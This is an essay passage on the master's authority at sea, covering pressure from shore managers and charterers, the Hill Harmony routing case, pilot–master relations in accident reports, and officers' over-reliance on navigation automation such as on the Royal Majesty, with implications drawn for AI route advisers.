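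Managers ashore are also in much closer contact with ships than they used to be. According to Linington's *Mutual disrespect* (2019), an article on research at Cardiff, most ships around 2000 faxed a daily report to their managers, whereas now they can transmit course, speed and engine data continuously. Seafarers' complaints in Cardiff University's *Training resource for ship operators* (2018) include late-night calls and repeated requests for the same information. A master who would once have reported a decision the next day may now have to justify it to the office before it is final.

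### Orders, threats and expectations

A manager who orders a master not to turn back from a storm plainly breaks SOLAS regulation V/34-1, which forbids preventing or restricting a master's safety decisions.

A threat of dismissal is harder to deal with. In *The master's responsibility*, Chubb recalls standing on the bridge of a loaded tanker at the height of the Somali piracy crisis. The captain was asked to arrive two days earlier by sailing through the high-risk area of the Gulf of Aden with no security on board, and told that the decision was ultimately his. Chubb understood this to mean that a captain who refused would be out of a job at the next port, and the ship changed course. Such a threat could well count as restricting the captain's decision, but a prosecutor would have to prove it, and the words spoken left the choice to him. Chubb now runs a maritime technology research firm,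 and he reports that salespeople say much the same thing when he asks awkward questions about automated bridge systems.

Often nobody orders or threatens the master. The master knows the schedule and the fuel budget, and may have heard what happened to a colleague who arrived late. SOLAS regulation V/34-1 hardly covers this standing expectation, because nobody has interfered with a particular decision. An AI adviser that displays a recommended route with its arrival time and fuel cost reminds the master of the expectation each time the screen updates.

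A charterer's claim for money leaves the master free to choose the route but attaches a financial cost to that choice afterwards. The leading English case on such claims concerns a master who rejected an expert routing firm's advice.

### The Hill Harmony

In 1994 the bulk carrier Hill Harmony made two voyages from Vancouver to Japan. Whistler International had time-chartered the ship and sub-chartered it to Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha, which sub-chartered it to Tokai Shipping for one of the voyages. The charterers ordered the great-circle route on the advice of Ocean Routes, a weather-routing firm. This route is the shortest path over the globe and curves north across the Pacific. The master refused both times and took the rhumb line, a longer, more southerly route that keeps a constant compass bearing. He had met heavy weather on the northern route the previous October, according to *The Hill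 Harmony*, a commentary in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly.

*Rhumb Line or Great Circle?*, an earlier commentary in the same journal, reports that the first voyage took about 7.7 days and 1,200 miles more than the northern route would have, and the second about four days and 900 miles more. The charterers put the cost of the extra time and fuel at almost $90,000, or roughly $7,700 a day, and deducted it from the hire. The companies above them in the charter chain went to arbitration in London to recover the money.

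Under the NYPE form, the master had to make the voyage with the "utmost despatch" and follow the charterers' orders on the ship's employment, meaning its commercial use. The owners remained responsible for navigation. The contract also incorporated the Hague-Visby Rules on the carriage of goods by sea, under which a carrier is not liable for a master's errors in navigation. The owners would therefore win if choosing an ocean route counted as navigation, but had to explain why the master had disobeyed if it counted as employment.

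The arbitrators heard no witnesses and had only a sketchy statement from the master, who said that the weather had damaged the ship on the northern route some months earlier. By a majority, they decided that this experience was not particularly relevant and that he should have followed the order. Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2000), an insurer's account of the appeals, explains that they also rejected the defence of an error in navigation, because he had chosen his route before sailing and had not altered course at sea.

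In the High Court, Mr Justice Clarke reversed them. He held that an order about which port to go to concerned employment, but an order about how to get there concerned navigation, like an order to pass one side of an island instead of the other. UK P&I Club's *Hill Harmony* points out that, on his view, the master did not have to justify the route at all. The Court of Appeal largely agreed, though it expected the route to be reasonable. A decision made in good faith to keep the ship out of dangerous weather was navigation, even if the master made it in port. Charterers were unhappy, and *Rights to Routes*, another commentary, warned that without a special clause they would be "at the mercy of masters".

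The House of Lords restored the arbitrators' award in December 2000. Lord Hobhouse reasoned that the choice of an ocean route is normally a matter of employment because it affects how the charterer can exploit the ship's earning capacity. According to the Law Gazette's summary, navigation covers matters of seamanship. There was evidence that 360 vessels had used the northern route over three months. In extracts in Steamship Mutual's *Time Charter* (2001), Lord Hobhouse said that a preference for calm waters was not a good reason to go south, since builders design ships to sail safely in heavy weather. Lord Bingham held that charterers may choose the route, subject to safety and the terms of the charter.

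None of the judges held that anyone could have stopped the master from turning south. V/34-1 limits who may interfere with a master's decision but does not settle who pays for it, which was the question in The Hill Harmony. A master can therefore be free to take the longer route while the owner is liable for the lost days. V/34-1 also protects the master's "professional judgement", whereas in the contract case the master's own perception of safety "was not determinative", according to the case note *Whistler International Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd (The Hill Harmony)*. The safety rule thus protects a master who sincerely believes that a route is dangerous but has little evidence for it, though the decision to avoid that route may still cost the employer a great deal of money.

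### What a master must show to depart from expert routing

After The Hill Harmony, a master who rejects the charterer's route for a whole voyage needs what UK P&I Club calls "a sound reason linked to safety". The reason has to concern the particular ship and voyage. In that case, bad weather one October was not a sound reason for two refusals the following winter and spring, but a forecast for the days of those voyages might have been, as might a surveyor's report on unrepaired damage.

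A master's reason for rejecting routing advice must also be one he had at the time. Lester Aldridge's *Arbitration ruling rejects retrospective weather report in charterparty dispute* describes London Arbitration 11/25, in which a routing company advised a northerly course to avoid a developing storm. The master went through the Kanmon Strait instead, calling it quicker and safer. The ship sailed about 320 miles farther and lost 1.192 days. Six months later, the owners obtained a report from a second routing agency, which preferred the master's route. The arbitrator gave the report no weight because the master had not relied on it when he chose his route, and found that the real purpose of the detour was a change of crew. The owners bore the cost of the extra time and fuel.

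Other arbitrators have given masters more leeway. Interlegal's *Deviation master followed a longer route whether decision was justified* describes a voyage from Thailand to China on which the master moved offshore to avoid fishing vessels and later altered course to reduce heavy rolling. The charterers cited a weather bureau's report on the deviation to justify deducting from the hire. The London tribunal rejected their claim because they had not shown that no reasonable master would have done the same. The majority in The Hill Harmony had expected the owners to justify the master's refusal, but this tribunal required the charterers to show that the master's decision was unreasonable. A master cannot know in advance which approach a tribunal will take.

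New York arbitration panels have also disagreed. In The Andros Mentor (1985), a master sailing from Vancouver to the Philippines rejected the route recommended by the charterer's weather service and took one about 688 miles longer, which the owner's weather service recommended. According to *Time Charters*, the panel called the master the "sole judge" of the best and safest course. Unlike the master of the Hill Harmony, however, he had the support of a second expert. In Reefer Express Lines v Cool Carriers, another panel held that a master could not take a longer voyage against the charterer's orders.

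Owners and charterers can settle some of this in the contract. After the Lords' decision, BIMCO, which drafts standard shipping terms, published a clause that lets the master leave the customary route on "reasonable grounds" of safety. Under BIMCO's *Weather Routeing Clause for Time Charter Parties 2006* (2006), the master also does not have to follow a routing service supplied by the charterer, though the ship must still report to it. West P&I's *Charterparty Considerations (1)* notes, citing a case called The Houda, that English law allows the master a reasonable delay to assess an order when there are reasonable doubts about its safety.

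A master's mistake in obeying orders can leave the owners better protected than a mistake in refusing them. Mondaq's *Mercuria Energy Trading PTE v Raphael Cotonor Investments Ltd* describes a dispute in which a master tried to follow the charterers' orders but anchored in the wrong place through a simple oversight. The arbitrators allowed the owners to rely on the defence of negligent navigation, which had failed for the owners of the Hill Harmony. An owner considering only this risk would prefer a master who follows the adviser and makes a slip to one who refuses and cannot justify the refusal.

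### Refusing an adviser with a good record

The 360 ships on the northern route counted against the master of the Hill Harmony, and a good AI adviser may have a record of many thousands of voyages. A better record makes a refusal harder to justify. A cautious master might object to 80% of the unsafe routes that an adviser recommends and to 10% of the safe ones. If one recommended route in ten is unsafe, the master is right in about 47% of objections. If one in a hundred is unsafe, that falls to about 7%, and if one in a thousand is, to below 1%. The master's judgement is equally good in all three cases, but when unsafe routes are rare, an owner or arbitrator who looks only at results will see a master whose objections are nearly always wrong.

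In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the forecast and the tracks of other ships are hard information, which an arbitrator can verify. A master's sense of how an old hull behaves in a following sea is mostly soft information, which may also be true but is harder to present as evidence.

The case left the safety exception intact. Lord Hobhouse said that a master may refuse an order that exposes the ship to a risk the owners have not agreed to bear, and in extreme situations must refuse it. Objections that prove wrong 93% of the time can still be reasonable, because a 7% chance of serious damage to a ship and its crew is an excellent reason to take another route. An adviser's record is an average over many ships, so it does not include what a master knows about this voyage, such as that the cargo has shifted or a hatch cover leaks. The master can write that information down before changing course.

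The reply works best where the master has independent evidence of that kind. It is weaker where the master merely distrusts the forecast, which is where the master depends most on the adviser. A master who avoids serious danger can still face a dispute. Glover reports in *Case Summaries* that one master set out on the charterers' recommended route north of Scotland, then turned back for the English Channel to avoid a storm with waves of more than 10 metres. The charterers argued that this breached the contract, and the dispute went to arbitration.

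### Following the advice into severe weather

Sunil Kapoor, chief operating officer of the Oesterreichischer Lloyd shipping group, described in 2026 what can happen when a master does not refuse. His company had taken over a twenty-year-old ship whose certificates and surveys were in order. The ship sailed via Cape Town to China, closely following weather-routing advice, and spent nearly ten days in severe weather. The voyage ended with structural damage and possible seawater in the holds. "From my side, I was just following instructions," the master said afterwards, according to the Cyprus Mail's report on Kapoor's article.

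The master had been sending detailed daily reports to the owners, charterers and managers. He assumed that somebody ashore was analysing them and would step in if the route was wrong, so he took silence from the office to mean that all was well. A standing order on the Herald of Free Enterprise had required its master to make a similar assumption, but apparently nobody had ordered this master to do so.

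In Kapoor's other case, a refrigerated ship's cargo of bananas ripened too early. The crew had sent temperature and ventilation logs every day to the charterers and their experts, who never replied. The captain had no special knowledge of fruit but had to explain the loss. Kapoor concludes that captains are liable for decisions that others shape.

He is a senior manager with more than forty years in shipping, so he is not simply taking the seafarers' side against the office. But he tells the stories without naming the ships, and the routing firm does not give its version. A different route might have been no better. The case does show that the two masters faced opposite risks. The master of the Hill Harmony refused the routing advice and cost his side almost $90,000, while the master of this ship followed it and brought back a damaged ship. An owner cannot legally recover anything from a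 router merely because a captain was too deferential, and the captain is usually the one investigators question.

### How often seafarers report pressure

Researchers at the Seafarers International Research Centre at Cardiff University made nine voyages, interviewed 400 officers and ratings, and analysed about 2,500 questionnaires completed by maritime professionals from Britain, China, Singapore, India and the Philippines. Linington reports that almost a third of the officers who responded said shore staff had prevented them from acting in the best interests of the crew, and 18% said the same of the ship. In one case, managers resisted a master's request to change course to avoid a typhoon.

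These are shares of people who say it has happened to them, so they don't show how many voyages it affects. They cover other officers as well as masters, and some of the disputes were about matters such as spare parts. Officers whom the office overruled will also tend to think the office was wrong. Even so, 18% is a lot for something that V/34-1 forbids whenever safety is at stake.

*'Between a rock and a hard place'* (Sampson, Turgo and colleagues, 2019) drew on 303 interviews in which officers and engineers responded to realistic scenarios. It found that distrust and fear interfered with decisions and produced "a degree of organisational paralysis". Linington adds that some seafarers follow instructions they believe to be unsafe but demand them in writing, and others put off acting while they wait for the office. A master who waits has not received an order, so nobody has obviously broken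 V/34-1, but the ship may be running out of sea room.

Other surveys offer less direct evidence. Maritime Professional's *Helm Report Says Workboat, OSV Safety Compromised* describes a survey drawing on 50 offshore companies, in which half of the respondents found it difficult to say no to a client or senior colleague who demanded something that might compromise safety. Many of the boats in that trade are not covered by SOLAS or the ISM Code. Nautilus Federation's *Nautilus social conditions survey respect for maritime professionals* reports that only 56% of masters in a 2021 survey by the seafarers' union Nautilus International saw themselves as an integral part of their company's management. A World Maritime University study of 4,372 seafarers of 99 nationalities found severe or potentially dangerous stress in about a third, according to *WMU Report Highlights Growing Strain on Seafarers'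 Work, Health and Retention*. That finding does not show how much of the stress comes from the office, though a tired master is presumably less inclined to argue with a charterer.

There is a good case that contact with the shore makes ships safer. A study for Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency found that the relationship between crews and shore staff varied a great deal from company to company. Where it worked, the two groups talked openly, and people usually rotated between ship and shore, which built trust. Despite his worries, Chubb has no doubt that having someone ashore review passage plans and watch a ship's track improves safety. Kapoor's master would have been better off with a manager who read his reports and telephoned him about the storm.

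The two positions are compatible, because a call with a warning affects a master very differently from a call with a deadline. But both come from the same office, and a master who has learned to dread calls about deadlines may stop volunteering information. Barely a third of the seafarers in the Cardiff research said they always told shore staff the whole truth about the situation on board.

### When every departure from AI advice is visible ashore

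A company that connects an AI route planner to its office can record each time the ship leaves the recommended route, and the extra fuel and hours this takes. Such records could help masters. In London Arbitration 11/25, the owners had no record from the time showing a real concern about safety. An entry with the forecast, the ship's motion and the master's reason would be much better evidence than a consultant's report written six months later. If masters across the fleet keep rejecting the same kind of advice, the company could also notice the pattern and look for a fault in the planner.

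A log of the master's departures from the advised route gives a lopsided account of the master's work, because it shows the extra fuel used on a longer route but not the damage avoided. On Kapoor's ship, where the master followed the advice closely, such a log might have been almost empty for the ten days in which the sea was damaging the hull. The company could try to correct for this by simulating the route not taken. But if the same planner runs the simulation, the result is not independent evidence and may repeat the error that led the master to reject the planner's route.

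Even a small cost per departure can matter a great deal. The model of Athey and colleagues gives a rough idea, if we add a cost *k* that the human bears each time they choose their own option over a proposal from the AI. This could be a loss of standing with the company, or just an unpleasant telephone call. As before, the human's favourite option is worth 1 and the AI's choice is worth 0.9 to them. The human departs from the AI's proposal only if 1 − *k* is more than 0.9, and up to that point their best effort is

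*e* = 1 − 0.9*E* − *Ek*

where *E* is again the probability that the AI finds an answer. With the best adviser (*E* = 0.99) and no cost, effort is 0.11. A cost of 0.05 reduces it to 0.06, and a cost of 0.1 reduces it to 0.01. That is exactly the effort of a human beside an AI that has the final say. The company has left the master's authority alone, and by making it slightly unpleasant to use, has removed its whole effect on how hard the master looks.

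In this version of the model, a wrong proposal never sinks the ship. A master who sees real disaster ahead has far more than 0.1 to gain by turning away, and most would presumably put up with the telephone calls to avoid it. The pressure should matter most on routes that are rough but probably safe. The Cardiff researchers did find some masters and officers who felt unable to act independently even in an emergency. But their work on relations between ship and shore, which ran from 2012 to 2016 according to Cardiff University's *Combatting crime and corruption in many of the world's ports*, was about pressure from people, so applying it to AI logs is an inference.

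Regulation V/34-1 would apply to a planner that delayed a safety manoeuvre until someone ashore approved it, but probably not to one that let the master turn and prompted the master for a reason afterwards. A compulsory form that appeared on the screen during a close encounter would fall between these two cases.

The log might also reach charterers. Under clause 11 of the NYPE form, they can already demand copies of the daily logs, with the course, distance and fuel consumption. A charterer with a list of departures from AI advice could add up the cost and complain about the master under clause 9. In disputes over a ship's speed and fuel consumption, a routing service's account can also displace the master's. Under BIMCO's *Evidence of Performance Clause 2006*, the ship's log is the evidence of the weather unless an independent routing service's final report, supported by official weather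 data, substantially contradicts it.

Masters who know that the office and the charterer will read their reasons for departing from the planner's advice will write them with those readers in mind. A master who thinks the planner underestimates how badly the ship rolls may instead enter a standard phrase such as "Heavy weather, safety of crew", which is quick to type, hard to challenge and avoids an argument about software with somebody ashore. The company will then have a complete record of departures from the advice but won't learn from it what is wrong with the planner.

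## The pilot, an adviser who knows more than the master

Ships' masters worked with a better-informed adviser, the harbour pilot, long before bridges had route planners. The pilot guides the ship for an hour or two while the master stays in command. Accident investigators have recorded many cases in which this arrangement failed, and their reports show how much the master's final authority achieves when the pilot knows more.

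### What the pilot knows and who gives the orders

In *Allision of Hong Kong-Registered Containership M/V Cosco Busan* (2009), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains that a ship takes on a pilot for knowledge of the harbour's tides, currents and procedures, and of the shape of its coast and bottom. IMO's *Recommendations on training and certification and on operational procedures for maritime pilots* (2004, resolution A.960) also list how shallow water and nearby banks change a ship's handling among the things a pilot should know. The pilot in turn needs the master's knowledge of the ship itself, including how fast it turns, how far it runs before stopping, and what is out of order that week.

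In practice the pilot usually tells the helmsman which heading or rudder angle to use and sets the engine speed, while the master or the officer of the watch supervises. Seafarers say that the pilot "has the conn". The ship follows the pilot's orders unless somebody intervenes.

Under A.960, a pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer of the watch of their duties for the ship's safety, and they must make sure someone monitors the pilot's actions "at all times". A practical reason for keeping the master responsible, according to the NTSB, is that somebody on board has to be ready to take over at short notice if the pilot falls ill or makes a serious mistake.

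Liability has tended to fall on the person in command. A 1995 study by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, *The operational relationship between ship masters/watchkeeping officers and marine pilots*, quotes the Canadian law of the time, which capped a pilot's liability for damage at $1,000 and left the owner and master liable even when the pilot was at fault. Several masters complained about this, but the Board found no sign that the cap had contributed to accidents.

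The Panama Canal is the well-known exception. Its regulations give the canal's pilot control of a ship's navigation and movement, so the same person holds both formal and real authority. This weakens the position of the master, who may be the only person on board able to stop a pilot's mistake.

### Briefings, plans and abort points

A.960 recommends that the master and pilot exchange information at the start of every pilotage and continue to do so along the way. They should agree on a plan, including what to do if something goes wrong, and discuss the weather, the traffic, the tugs and any defects in the ship. A printed card may support this conversation but should not replace it.

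An agreed passage plan sets out the ship's courses and where it will turn. With the plan on the chart, an officer who could never pilot the ship can still see that it has missed a turn. According to UK P&I Club's *International Best Practices for Maritime Pilotage*, the master often cannot finish the plan alone, because some details only become available once the pilot is on board.

Canadian officials disagreed about whether such plans are useful. In 1994 the Transportation Safety Board asked the Department of Transport to make pilotage authorities publish official passage plans. The department refused, arguing that a pilot constantly adjusts to wind, current and traffic, so that a plan has "limited, if any, practical value". The Board replied that pilots could still explain what they intended to do. The Board seems right, because the officer needs the plan only to notice when the pilot departs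 from it and ask why, though the pilot may well have a good reason.

An abort point is the last place from which the ship can still stop, anchor or turn back safely. If the master and pilot agree beforehand on the conditions for passing it, such as a minimum visibility, the master only has to check whether they are met, not judge the pilot's skill. A.960 calls for contingency plans but does not mention abort points. *Pilot–Master Interaction* (Smirnov, 2026) lists abort criteria among the decisions that need a clear owner on the bridge. Smirnov, who has spent more than 18 years in command, describes situations in which several people see a danger but each assumes someone else is dealing with it.

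All of this depends on the bridge team tracking the ship's position independently. Officers have independent evidence about the pilot's work if they take bearings and plot them, but not if they only write down the position the pilot gives them.

### What masters, officers and pilots say about each other

The Canadian study began with 273 accidents and incidents involving ships under pilotage between 1981 and 1992. Investigators attributed 200 of them mainly to human factors. In 84 of these, the main problem was misunderstanding, inattention or poor communication between the pilot and the ship's officers, and in 91 it was misjudgement by the pilot or master. The Board then sent a questionnaire to 1,300 people and received replies from 142 masters, 52 bridge officers and 130 pilots. The table gives the share of each group who said that something happens "always" or "often".

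| | Masters | Officers | Pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer asks when unsure of the pilot's intentions | 76% | 90% | 39% |
| The officer monitors the ship's movements | 95% | 96% | 51% |
| The master checks that the pilot's plan suits the ship | 83% | 81% | 37% |
| The pilot tells the master the manoeuvring plan | 49% | 58% | 79% |

Each group thinks better of its own conduct than the other group does. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada suggests that officers may be monitoring the ship without telling the pilot, who then feels alone. But 92% of masters said that officers are at least sometimes reluctant to question a pilot's decision, and one wrote, "We often take the pilot's word as gospel." Of the officers, 77% agreed that this reluctance exists at least sometimes. (The study's text puts the officers' figure at 81%, which appears to include those who left the question blank.)

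This reluctance can lead to accidents. The bulk carrier Halifax grounded in the St. Lawrence in 1991 after the pilot turned too early. The officer of the watch had noted the time when the pilot reported the ship's position by radio, but had not plotted that position on the chart. The tanker Irving Nordic had struck bottom in the same area two months earlier after the same mistake.

Masters who used their authority did not always do better. The master of the chemical tanker Lake Anina directed the ship himself while leaving Montreal in 1990 because he knew how it handled. He and the pilot had different ideas about how to make the turn, the master's prevailed, and the ship grounded over a buried pipeline. One pilot complained that some masters quietly gave the helmsman orders that differed from his, and said this had nearly caused collisions.

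Only a quarter of the questionnaires came back, and the accident files do not show how many pilotages went well. This evidence therefore cannot show that deferring to pilots is a bad policy overall. Deferring to them may prevent many more accidents than it causes.

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended that officers demonstrate skills in bridge resource management before renewing their certificates. Training in these skills teaches officers to use everyone on the bridge and to question the person giving the orders. According to the Board's *TSB Recommendation M95-10* (2026), the government still had not required officers to demonstrate them after more than 30 years. Between January 2017 and December 2021, 1,403 seafarers took an approved course to obtain a new certificate, but 1,949 renewed theirs based on time at sea. The Board objects that nobody checks what they learned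 at sea, and an officer can spend years on a bridge where no one questions the pilot.

### The Cosco Busan

On 7 November 2007 the container ship Cosco Busan left Oakland in dense fog. The pilot had worked in San Francisco Bay for 26 years. The master was there for the first time and had joined his company two weeks before. He and the third officer signed a checklist stating that the master and pilot had agreed on the passage plan, the weather and the use of the tug, but the ship's voyage recorder captured no such discussion. Half an hour after leaving the berth, the ship hit the protective fendering around a tower of the Bay Bridge and spilled about 53,500 gallons of fuel oil.

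The pilot usually found the centre of the span by keeping a radar range ring on the edge of a nearby island. On the way out he asked the master about some red triangles on the electronic chart, which were standard symbols for the buoys on either side of the tower. The master answered, "This is on bridge", and the pilot apparently took this to mean the centre of the span. Soon after, he decided that the radar was unreliable and steered for the triangles instead.

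The NTSB concluded that prescription medicines had probably impaired the pilot's thinking. The master could not have known about the medicines, but he heard a veteran pilot ask a newcomer about an ordinary symbol on a chart of the pilot's own harbour. The NTSB thought the question should have made him doubt the pilot and follow the ship's position more closely. The probable causes it found included the pilot's impairment, the poor communication between the two men, and the master's "ineffective oversight" of the pilot.

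By then the master had little to check the pilot against, because he had never asked which route the pilot meant to take. The company required its crews to plan each passage from berth to berth, but this crew had not. The plan that the company later gave investigators was written after the accident.

The master could have questioned the departure without local knowledge. The harbour's safety plan recommended that ships stay at the berth when visibility was below half a nautical mile, and the traffic service had reported a quarter of a mile or less. One crew member remarked in Mandarin that American ships would not sail in such conditions. The master told investigators he had expected the authorities to close the port if sailing was unsafe, so he took the open port as permission to sail.

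About three minutes before the impact, a traffic service operator saw that the ship was off its expected track and radioed a warning to the pilot, using his code name, "Romeo". The master was at first unsure what the call was about. The operator confused the pilot by calling the ship's direction of travel its heading, and did not say that the ship was getting close to the tower. The NTSB could not determine whether a clearer warning would have prevented the accident.

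The NTSB attributed the master's passivity partly to the gap in experience, which mattered more in the fog, and partly to culture, citing research that people from Asian societies tend to defer more to authority. The gap in experience is the more convincing explanation, because the reluctance to question pilots was not limited to Chinese crews. Large majorities of the masters and officers in the Canadian survey reported it too.

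### Seeing the danger and acting too late

The master of the bulk carrier Algoma Verity did question his pilot. The ship grounded twice in the Delaware River on 8 January 2025, about 15 minutes apart, according to the NTSB's *Grounding of Dry Bulk Carrier Algoma Verity* (2026). The pilot, who had more than 25 years' experience on the river, had kept the ship to the right of the dredged channel because he expected the current to push it left. The tide was less than half as high as predicted, and the current was probably weaker than predicted too. After the first grounding, the pilot continued outside the channel and sped up.

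The master repeatedly told the pilot that the ship was out of position. He pointed out that a buoy marking the right-hand edge of the channel lay almost straight ahead, and the pilot replied, "We're going to be fine." The master told investigators that he was about to take over when the ship grounded again. Repairs cost an estimated $6.6 million.

This master had evidence of his own and the right to act on it, but he and the pilot had not agreed when he would stop objecting and take over. Earlier in the passage, he saw the ship leave the channel and said nothing because the water there was deep enough. That was reasonable, but afterward leaving the channel no longer counted as a reason to stop. Taking over sooner might not have saved the ship, since the master would have had to handle it in a river the pilot knew much better, but he could at least have stopped the engine.

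Junior officers find it even harder to challenge a pilot when they have doubts. When the container ship Ever Forward missed a turn in Chesapeake Bay in 2022, the master had gone to dinner. The third officer correctly announced the heading and speed but didn't say that the ship should have turned. The pilot, who was looking at his phone, acknowledged the report and did nothing, according to gCaptain, and the ship grounded a minute later.

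A second expert does not solve this problem if nobody makes sure they are watching. In August 2024 the container ship Maersk Shekou entered the Australian port of Fremantle in a squall with two pilots on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Collision between container ship Maersk Shekou and tall ship STS Leeuwin II* (2025) found that the first pilot never ordered the helmsman to turn into the harbour. The helmsman kept steering the last heading he had been given, working against the tugs that were meant to turn the ship. The second pilot was making a non-essential telephone call, and the rest of the bridge team did not notice what the helmsman was doing. The ship hit a moored sailing ship and the wharf, and two people had minor injuries.

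### What carries over to an AI adviser

Masters and officers on these ships deferred to pilots largely because the pilots knew more, and they will have the same reason to defer to a good AI adviser. The remedies should also work with AI, at least those that do not require the master to know as much as the adviser. An officer starting a watch could review the system's planned route, and the master could set a distance from other ships at which the officer must slow down, whatever the system recommends.

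An AI adviser that only recommends a course leaves the master in a stronger position than a pilot does, because a person must still give the order, whereas a pilot's order takes effect unless somebody objects. A company that connects the adviser to the autopilot gives up this advantage.

A pilot holds a licence for a particular stretch of water, and A.960 recommends that authorities check the pilot's knowledge and health at least every five years. An AI adviser may change with every software update, so a test of last year's version may not apply to the one on the bridge. However, an authority could run the current version through thousands of simulated approaches, including some too dangerous to try with a pilot. A licence doesn't guarantee that a pilot is fit to work, either. The Cosco Busan's pilot had one, and the NTSB blamed the US Coast Guard for failing to act on the medical information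 he had reported.

The master can also question a pilot. If the Algoma Verity's pilot had explained that he was keeping right because the current would push the ship left, the master could have watched for that push and noticed that it wasn't coming. An AI adviser could allow the same check by displaying the current and drift it expects. That would be more useful than a fluent justification, which may not reflect how the system reached its recommendation. The Cosco Busan's master said that his pilot's "cold face" had discouraged him from talking. Software may be easier to challenge in this respect, because the master doesn't need to worry about offending it.

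Pilots share the danger of a grounding because they are on board, and they may lose their licences afterwards. An AI adviser has nothing to lose, though its manufacturer may, depending on who is liable. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because the pilots of the Ever Forward and the Maersk Shekou used their phones despite being on board.

The length of the job matters more. A pilot's arrival is a natural time for a briefing, and the crew has to pay close attention for only a few hours. When the pilot leaves, the master goes back to navigating the ship and stays in practice. An AI adviser may run for an entire three-week crossing, with no natural time for a briefing and no period when the master navigates without it. But the master also has time to learn how a single system behaves, instead of meeting a new pilot in every port.

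The master also informs the pilot, who needs to know how the ship handles. An AI adviser connected to the ship's sensors may already have most of that information. The master would then add what the sensors miss, for example that the helmsman is new and hesitates over orders in English.

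## Depending on machines to know the situation

An AI adviser can catch what an officer misses when alone and tired on the bridge at four in the morning. If a thermal camera picks up an unlit fishing boat that the officer has overlooked, the officer learns about it, perhaps early enough to act. The adviser has then added to the master's real authority, because deciding how to respond to the boat requires knowing it is there.

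The trouble starts when people on a ship's bridge have worked with a good machine for so long that they no longer find things out any other way. Accident reports show this happening with equipment much simpler than AI.

### What fleets report

Torsten Pedersen, who runs ship management for the ships that the container line CMA CGM owns, advocates AI watchkeeping. Earlier, at the shipowner Seaspan, he took a system from the firm Orca AI from small trials to 100 ships. His team used its data to study how ships manoeuvred on arrival and departure, when mistakes have the worst consequences, and gave the captains feedback. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* reports that the team saw safety improve immediately. Some of the risky patterns came from pilots' decisions, and the company could use the data to discuss specifics with them.

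The only number in this account, 100 ships, measures how widely Seaspan used the system, not how well it worked. The article gives no accident rates and no comparison with ships that lacked the system. The captains may have improved because the feedback taught them something, or because they knew managers were studying their manoeuvres. Ships would be safer in either case, but the improvement would not show how an officer reacts when the system misses a boat.

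Yarden Gross, chief executive of Orca AI, which sells the system, makes a fairly modest claim for it. He says that it takes over tedious, repeatable tasks and that there will always be a human in the loop. Pedersen says that a company whose crews are "happy with just being on board" will get no benefit from the technology, which helps people with ability and motivation to be as good as they can be. If Pedersen is right, the system does least for the weak officers who most need help. His argument also assumes that able officers stay able after years of working with the system.

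### How the Royal Majesty's officers stopped checking

Dependence on a machine tends to build up in steps. Officers start looking at the display first, because it brings everything together and is nearly always right. They then drop their other checks, which seem only to confirm what the display has shown. The skills they no longer use begin to fade. When something contradicts the display, they find a reason to disregard it. Most of this happened on the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, without any AI.

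The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver to correct for wind and current. Within about an hour, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, and doesn't account for sideways drift caused by wind and sea. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship drifted west-southwest for about 34 hours before running aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

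The ship drifted 17 miles in 34 hours, or half a knot. At its speed of about 14 knots, the direction it travelled differed from the direction it pointed by roughly two degrees, which nobody on the bridge could have felt.

The receiver did signal the change by chirping for one second and displaying "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no satellite solution) on a screen about three inches high in the chart room behind the main console. The installer had not connected a louder external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the makers of the autopilot had not programmed it to read the mark, because they expected a failed receiver to send blank or frozen positions. The map on the radar screen therefore kept showing the ship on its track.

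The officers plotted the ship's position on the chart every hour, as the master required, but they copied the coordinates from the GPS receiver. The map used the same source, so the plots agreed with it. A second receiver, which used land-based Loran-C radio signals, apparently worked throughout the voyage. The chief officer testified that he compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the gap by then was about 14 miles. The NTSB concluded that nobody was making deliberate cross-checks.

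The officers also relied on an alarm that could not have worked. It compared the receiver's position, *G*, with a position *D* that the autopilot calculated by its own dead reckoning, and sounded when

|*G* − *D*| > 200 metres

Once the receiver had fallen back on dead reckoning, it calculated *G* from the same compass and speed log as *D*, so the difference between them stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted. The difference between *G* and the Loran-C position, |*G* − *L*|, would have grown by about half a mile an hour. Officers expected the two receivers to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda, so the gap would have started to look wrong after two or three hours. The ship carried both receivers, but nobody had configured the autopilot to compare them.

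The NTSB called what the officers had done "primary/backup inversion." The letters on the receiver's screen were the primary sign that something was wrong, and the alarm was a backup. The officers had come to treat the alarm's silence as proof that they did not need to look at the screen.

### Explaining away the warnings

On the second evening, the chief officer was waiting for the buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. An echo appeared on the radar when and where he expected it, but it probably came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 17 miles farther west. The glare of the setting sun kept him from identifying the buoy by eye. He did not mention this to the master or to the second officer, who took over the watch at 20:00.

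Half an hour later, lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The red lights were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the lanes cannot normally see. The second officer did not see the next buoy, but when the master asked about it, he said he had. He explained afterwards that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. After 22:00 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing.

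Each of his dismissals was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose he thought there was one chance in 10,000 that the GPS was wrong by miles, which is not foolish after years of good service. The table gives invented but plausible figures for how much more likely each warning would be if the ship were off track than if it were on track. Multiplying the initial odds by each figure in turn gives the odds after all the warnings.

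| Warning | Times likelier if off track | Chance of being off track, judged on this warning alone | Chance after combining the warnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| High red lights to port | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| Missing buoy | 20 | 0.2% | 17% |
| White water ahead | 50 | 0.5% | 91% |

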